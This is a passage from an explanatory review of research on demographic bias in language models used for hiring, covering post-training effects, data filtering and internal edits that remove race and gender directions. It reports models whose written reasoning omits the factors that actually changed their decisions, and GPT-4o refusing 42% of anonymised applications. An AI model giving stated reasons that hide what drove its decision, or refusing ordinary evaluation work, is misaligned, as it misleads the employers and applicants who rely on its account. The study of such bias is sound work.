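To explain why disabled candidates did worst, Wang and colleagues looked at Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which is public. They had GPT-5.4 models classify 110,295 examples about safety. Gender came up in 5.8%, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

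They then measured how each label affected the decision inside the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They changed one candidate's label, such as from non-disabled to disabled, and recorded at each layer how far this moved the model's internal state toward choosing that candidate. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect of the label "Black" by +0.440, "female" by +0.267 and "disabled" by −0.083.

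The order matches the training data, with race first, gender second and disability last. With only three groups, though, the order would match by chance one time in six. The last layer is also weak internal evidence, because the model's answer follows almost directly from it, so measuring it largely repeats the hiring result. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive. A stronger test would add examples about disability to the fine-tuning data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

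A model can also treat groups differently internally even when its decisions are equal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), models' hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups of candidates, but the internal signals that influenced hiring did.

### A second comparison, with names

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) also compared ten models with their pretrained versions. Wang and colleagues had tested almost none of these ten models. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The applicants' names signaled their race and gender, and their graduation years signaled their age.

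Post-training raised the callback rate of Black applicants by about 1.5 percentage points relative to White applicants, and that of women by 1.1 points relative to men. A few models accounted for most of this change. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 points less often than White applicants, and post-training narrowed the gap to 0.2 points. In Granite 4, post-training turned a 6.5-point gap against Black applicants into a 1.0-point gap in their favor. Without these two models, the average shift on race was close to zero.

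Before post-training, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had a clear bias against Black names in a hiring task that never mentions race. Post-training almost entirely removed the bias from these decisions. This is important evidence against the claim that training only hides bias, although the researchers did not test whether the bias survives elsewhere in these models.

Post-training also created a bias against older applicants. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose applicants over 45, and across all ten, the callback rate for older applicants fell by 3.6 points relative to the rate for those aged 35 or under. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap against older applicants. Older applicants are among those suing the software company Workday over its screening tools, and a US federal judge allowed the case to proceed in June 2026.

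Bone and colleagues also found that qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% after it, while demographics explained 1.5% before and 1.6% after. In these models, post-training made qualifications count for more, while the overall role of demographics barely changed.

The finished models also agreed with one another more than the pretrained models did, which matters if many employers use them. At least nine of the ten pretrained models passed over the same applicant 5.6% of the time. For the finished models, this rose to 17.3%, averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

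### Higher scores and lower pay for women

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a 10-point scale. The effect was largest in GPT-4o and not significant in Llama 3.3. Résumés with female names also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan. The careers on the résumés were still American, so the study tests the Japanese language and format more than the Japanese job market.

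Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated the gap because nothing else distinguished the two versions. Real résumés contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés from Singapore that still mentioned languages, hobbies and activities. Résumés with cues typical of Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues typical of Malay or Indian women, which is the opposite of the bias in the name-based audits.

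The direction of the bias can also change between two questions about the same person. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and generally rated the women as more qualified. But when asked to set a salary, all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and was largest, at 11 cents, when Mistral 7B set salaries for consultants.

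The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models were not trading a job offer against a lower salary. One possible explanation is that post-training covered hiring choices far more than pay, and that the salaries still follow figures in the pretraining text, where women earn less. The researchers did not test this.

A near-zero average can also conceal stereotypes about particular jobs. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports on an audit, published in November 2026, in which gender bias accumulated from résumé writing to screening and affected recommended pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but screening disadvantaged women in some male-dominated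 occupations and favored them in some female-dominated ones. The average would therefore hide the bias that an employer who hires only engineers would encounter.

### Biases that models do not mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an employer could catch bias by reading a model's written reasoning. They used a language model to suggest features that might affect a decision, then to write two versions of each application that differed in one feature. A feature counted as an unmentioned bias if it significantly changed the decisions and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

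One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, biases the models did not mention shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, every unmentioned gender bias favored women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favored minority applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio as a reason to reject one version of an application and as an acceptable risk in the other.

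Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases, partly because it discussed demographics openly. In one admissions decision, its reasoning counted an applicant's background as adding "diversity value".

These results complicate the idea of hidden bias. The bias was hidden in that the models' stated reasons omitted a factor that changed the outcome, but it favored the groups that web text tends to disparage. The hiring task covered only software engineering, so the same models might favor men for other jobs.

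### Whether this is overcorrection

A common explanation is that pretraining gives the model a preference for men and White people, raters penalize answers that show it, and RLHF then overcorrects. Hoffstedde and colleagues discuss this explanation but say their design cannot establish a cause. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate about a similar explanation, and Arcuschin and colleagues offer overcorrection as a hypothesis.

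The matched pairs are good evidence that post-training as a whole causes part of the shift, but they do not isolate the effect of RLHF, which is only one part of post-training.

The limited evidence on separate training stages points mostly to supervised fine-tuning as the source of the shift. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four versions of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender in the prompts. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the final reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, almost three-quarters of the shift came from supervised fine-tuning and about a sixth from DPO. The study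 tested stories rather than hiring decisions, but Bone and colleagues also traced the age bias that emerged in Olmo models to supervised fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning data does not easily explain the reversal. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. After fine-tuning, the model assumed a woman more often across occupations, but it still did so more for some jobs than for others, in the same stereotyped pattern as before.

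The word "correction" does not always fit, either, because it implies that the pretrained model favored men. Gemma 3 did, and post-training brought it almost exactly to zero without overshooting. The pretrained version of Nemotron Nano 3 already favored women by 3.3 points, and post-training raised this to 9.8, so there was no bias against women to correct. Of the cases above, only Granite 4 changed which gender it favored, and it ended just 1 point past neutral.

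To test the hypothesis properly, a developer could make two copies of a model after supervised fine-tuning. One would go through preference training on ordinary data, and the other on the same data without any pairs that concern discrimination. If only the first copy came to favor women and Black applicants, raters' choices about discrimination would be the cause.

### How this fits with dialect prejudice

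The hiring results seem to conflict with the finding that models still judge speakers of African American English harshly. Differences in which models the studies tested could explain part of this conflict, but not all of it. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names more than any other model in the audit by Gao and colleagues, yet it rated tweets in African American English below the same tweets in standard English when Kondapally and colleagues tested it.

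A name like Lakisha or a statement of the applicant's race is a familiar cue in discussions of discrimination, and fine-tuning data about fairness contain many such discussions. Standard preference data contain nothing comparable about dialect, so a model can learn to favor applicants it identifies as Black and still rate applicants lower for using African American English.

The tasks also differ. A résumé gives the model information about education and experience, while a tweet contains nothing relevant to a job or a criminal trial. In the matched pairs, the advantage of Black candidates fell by almost half when their work experience was missing. The wording of the job advertisement matters too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the advertisement stressed traits such as assertiveness, and communal language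 partly reversed the effect.

GPT-3.5 comes closest to fitting the claim of hidden bias. It described Black people favorably when the prompt named their race, but it judged their dialect harshly and called back fewer applicants with Black names. Later models still described Black people favorably and judged their dialect harshly, as far as researchers have tested, but they did not call back fewer applicants with Black names.

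Nobody has yet varied the name and the dialect in the same application. Researchers could give identical résumés a typically Black name, a typically White name or no name, and attach a cover letter in either dialect. If a Black name raised an applicant's chances while the dialect lowered them, the difference between the cues would be enough to explain the conflict. If the dialect made no difference alongside a full résumé, the task would explain the conflict.

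## Ways of reducing bias outside preference training

Preference training starts from a model that has already learned stereotypes, and it can only teach differences that raters notice between two answers. Reward models that record disagreement, and methods that match the proportions of raters' preferences, change how the judgments count but not what raters notice. A developer could instead change the text before the model learns from it, or edit the finished model's internals. Testing these methods where preference training fails would show whether the problem is specific to preference training or whether bias is hard to remove by any method.

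### Labeling the pretraining text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on labeled text. Software scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. The model learned from both kinds, and to generate text, the researchers prompted it with the marker for acceptable sentences. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Discarding toxic documents also reduced toxicity but, unlike labeling, made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

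The researchers also tried introducing the labels later, after models had trained on ordinary text for the first 50% or 90% of the run. Both versions ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels from the start. This suggests that it is easier to prevent unwanted behavior than to train it away. However, this is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the researchers left out their reinforcement learning runs, which had not given competitive results.

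The study measured toxicity, not social bias. The software would probably have marked "Italian women make wonderful mothers" as acceptable because it is polite, so asking for acceptable text would not make such sentences rarer.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labeling in a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

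1. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, partly with a classifier that had learned from GPT-4's labels.
2. A Llama model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm.
3. Text with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and gives the reason.
4. A model turned these conversations into educational articles about ethics.
5. The researchers scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can then avoid wording that makes the marker likely to come next.

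All versions of the model then received the same instruction and safety training, and afterwards they refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often each version then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
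| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| Full method, with the warning marker | 8.4% |

Filtering out harmful text alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such text does not learn how to respond to it. Adding the warning marker lowered the rate of harmful responses by 11.6 points, the largest drop from any single step. Refusals and articles about ethics together lowered it by 13.6 points. The model did about as well as an ordinary model on standard tests of ability. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model refused more harmless requests.

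Rewriting can also lose information. One example in the paper is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent tells a child that lynching was connected to racism, but the excerpt in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

These results concern requests for harmful content. A model that still refuses to write a racist joke after mathematics training could also suggest construction work more often to people who write in African American English.

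### Pretraining text and social bias

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes directly in 25 models of one billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the lean toward stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs by 3.70 percentage points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

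Chance could explain differences of this size. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models trained on the same text but with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and other random choices in training. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to act during pretraining, and Christian and colleagues also stress pretraining because reward models inherit values from it. But knowing that bias begins in pretraining is not enough to prevent it. Models trained on the 25 mixtures of text mostly showed similar patterns of stereotypes, though none of the mixtures was designed to reduce bias.

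Edits aimed at one bias have worked better. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on a collection of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, so "she is a nurse" would be joined by "he is a nurse". This made the collection 59% larger. The model trained on it learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and it ended with clearly less bias. Adding the same number of plain duplicates slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction came from reversing the gender.

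These models fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, but training one takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. BERT, an older and larger model of the same kind, takes more than 500. The shorter training time lets researchers try many versions of the training text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited part of the pretraining text of OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They picked professions for which a model did better when a pronoun fit the stereotype, such as a male developer. In every document that mentioned one of these professions, they changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender, then repeated that part of pretraining with the edited text. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models. They measured the gap right after this training, so the result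 does not show whether the improvement would last through the rest of pretraining.

The edit is crude because it changes pronouns even when they refer to someone else in the document. In a biography of Florence Nightingale that mentioned nursing, it would change "she" to "he" where the text refers to her.

Gendered terms are unusually easy to swap in training text because English pronouns come in pairs. Replacing "Italy" with "Germany" to break the link with "lazy" would also introduce factual errors, such as placing Rome in Germany. When Trhlik and colleagues further trained finished models on swapped text, swapping racial terms reduced bias less than swapping gendered ones.

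Deleting the sentences that state an association might not be enough either. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", from the data used for a stretch of training. The models learned fewer of these facts, but they were still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer would be. If models learn stereotypes in the same way, they learn them partly from text that never states them.

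### What filters remove

Most filtering in practice targets something other than bias. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later.

Such filters can remove text by and about the groups that a developer wants to protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from a large web crawl. One was a blocklist of sexual vocabulary that developers have used to filter pretraining data. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught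 slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not measure how much more text about transgender people the filters would remove from the web as a whole.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary filtering could be lower. But some of the errors are plain, such as flagging a sentence that praised two queer characters in a story.

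Quality filters, which developers use to keep well-written text, may do similar damage. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that a model was worse at predicting slang terms when a quality classifier scored their example sentences low. Toxicity scores had no significant relation to the model's performance. This is only a correlation, but a quality filter could have the same effect on African American English if it treats the dialect as bad writing and removes it. The model would then learn about the dialect's speakers mostly from what other people write about them.

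Earlier findings on filtering training data conflict. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which it amplified social bias, while Trhlik and colleagues cite two in which it reduced bias. The difference may depend on what the filter removes. Removing insults should help, but also removing a group's own writing could cancel the benefit.

### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

An employer can tell a model not to discriminate, even though it cannot repeat the model's pretraining. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns. One instruction explicitly told the model neither to favor nor to penalize historically disadvantaged groups. When added to a simple prompt, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview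 rates below about 2 percentage points in four open models.

The researchers then added realistic detail, such as the company's name, the location and text from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one Mistral model grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference. Having the commercial models write out their reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

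Removing applicants' names can lead a model to refuse the task, and other details can still reveal race. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced Japanese applicants' names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored résumés that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over ones that mentioned Georgetown or Emory.

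They therefore edited the models' internal states. They averaged a model's states separately over texts about Black people and texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read an application, they moved its state along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, at every layer and every token. If texts with Black names averaged −1 along the race direction and texts with White names averaged 3, the edit would set the value along that direction to 1 for every candidate and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

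This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also reduced the gaps for college affiliation, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. An earlier attempt that Karvonen and Marks cite only halved the bias and generalized poorly to new prompts. The table shows the edit's effect on general knowledge and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

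| Model | Knowledge score, before | Knowledge score, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit caused little loss of knowledge except in the smallest model. Karvonen and Marks attribute the new acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B, whose overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If the model had started with a race gap and a gender gap of 12 points each, as large as any average gap in the study, closing both by accepting more White and more male candidates would have raised overall acceptance by only 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient toward everyone.

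The method requires access to a model's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI do not give their customers. It also covered only two races and two genders. Reducing the bias against older applicants that post-training created in some models would require a separate direction.

A related approach switches off individual neurons. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing a small set of neurons reduced stereotyped answers with little effect on software engineering tasks. The paper leaves tests on generative and instruction-trained models to future work.

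### Blindness or awareness

Karvonen and Marks made models blind to race. The argument for this is that a model cannot base a decision on information it does not have, whatever the prompt says. Sun and colleagues instead reduced biased word pairings in Llama 3 by making it more aware that "black" can mean a race. Greater awareness could help because a model has to detect a stereotype before it can correct for it.

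The two results are consistent because the biases had different causes. In hiring, the models recognized the candidate's group and favored it, so removing that information eliminated the advantage. In the word pairings, Llama 3 treated "black" as a color, and its trained caution about race did not take effect. Erasing race would probably not have changed those pairings. Making a hiring model more aware of race could widen the gap, since the models already favored Black candidates. Neither team tried its remedy on the other's task, so these predictions are untested.

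If a model marks down African American English because it signals race, erasing the direction that represents race inside the model might help. Erasing it would do nothing if the model is reacting to spelling and grammar that look irregular, and Hofmann and colleagues' tests with random errors suggest that this reaction could account for up to half of the effect. Training on matched pairs aims to teach a model to ignore the dialect itself, with mixed results so far. But a chatbot that should ignore dialect when it rates an applicant may still need to recognize it to reply in the user's dialect.

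Some tasks require information about race and gender. For example, a model cannot judge whether a landlord's refusal was racially discriminatory without considering the tenant's race. Karvonen and Marks therefore recommend their edit for particular decisions and do not try to remove all knowledge of race and gender.

Even in hiring, people disagree about whether a model should ignore an applicant's group. Ignoring it gives identical résumés the same result, but doesn't help an applicant whose résumé is weaker because they went to a worse school. An employer who wants to take such disadvantages into account may need a model that uses information about an applicant's group, which others would call discrimination. Experiments can measure the gap between groups under either policy, but they can't show which policy is right.

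### Deciding which associations are harmful

Acting before or after preference training avoids some of its limits. Pretraining has no KL penalty to hold the model near a biased reference, and an internal edit can affect decisions that raters never compare. But someone still has to specify what to remove. Nadkarni and colleagues needed a list of professions and used US labor statistics to determine the stereotypical gender for each. Karvonen and Marks had to choose which attributes to target, and chose race and gender. Maini and colleagues relied on GPT-4's labels to identify harmful text. GPT-4 had itself been trained on human feedback, so its raters' judgments probably influenced which text the new model saw.

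A developer who has identified an association still has to decide how far to change it. For example, a developer adjusting the pronouns used with "nurse" has to choose between an even split and the actual share of women in nursing.
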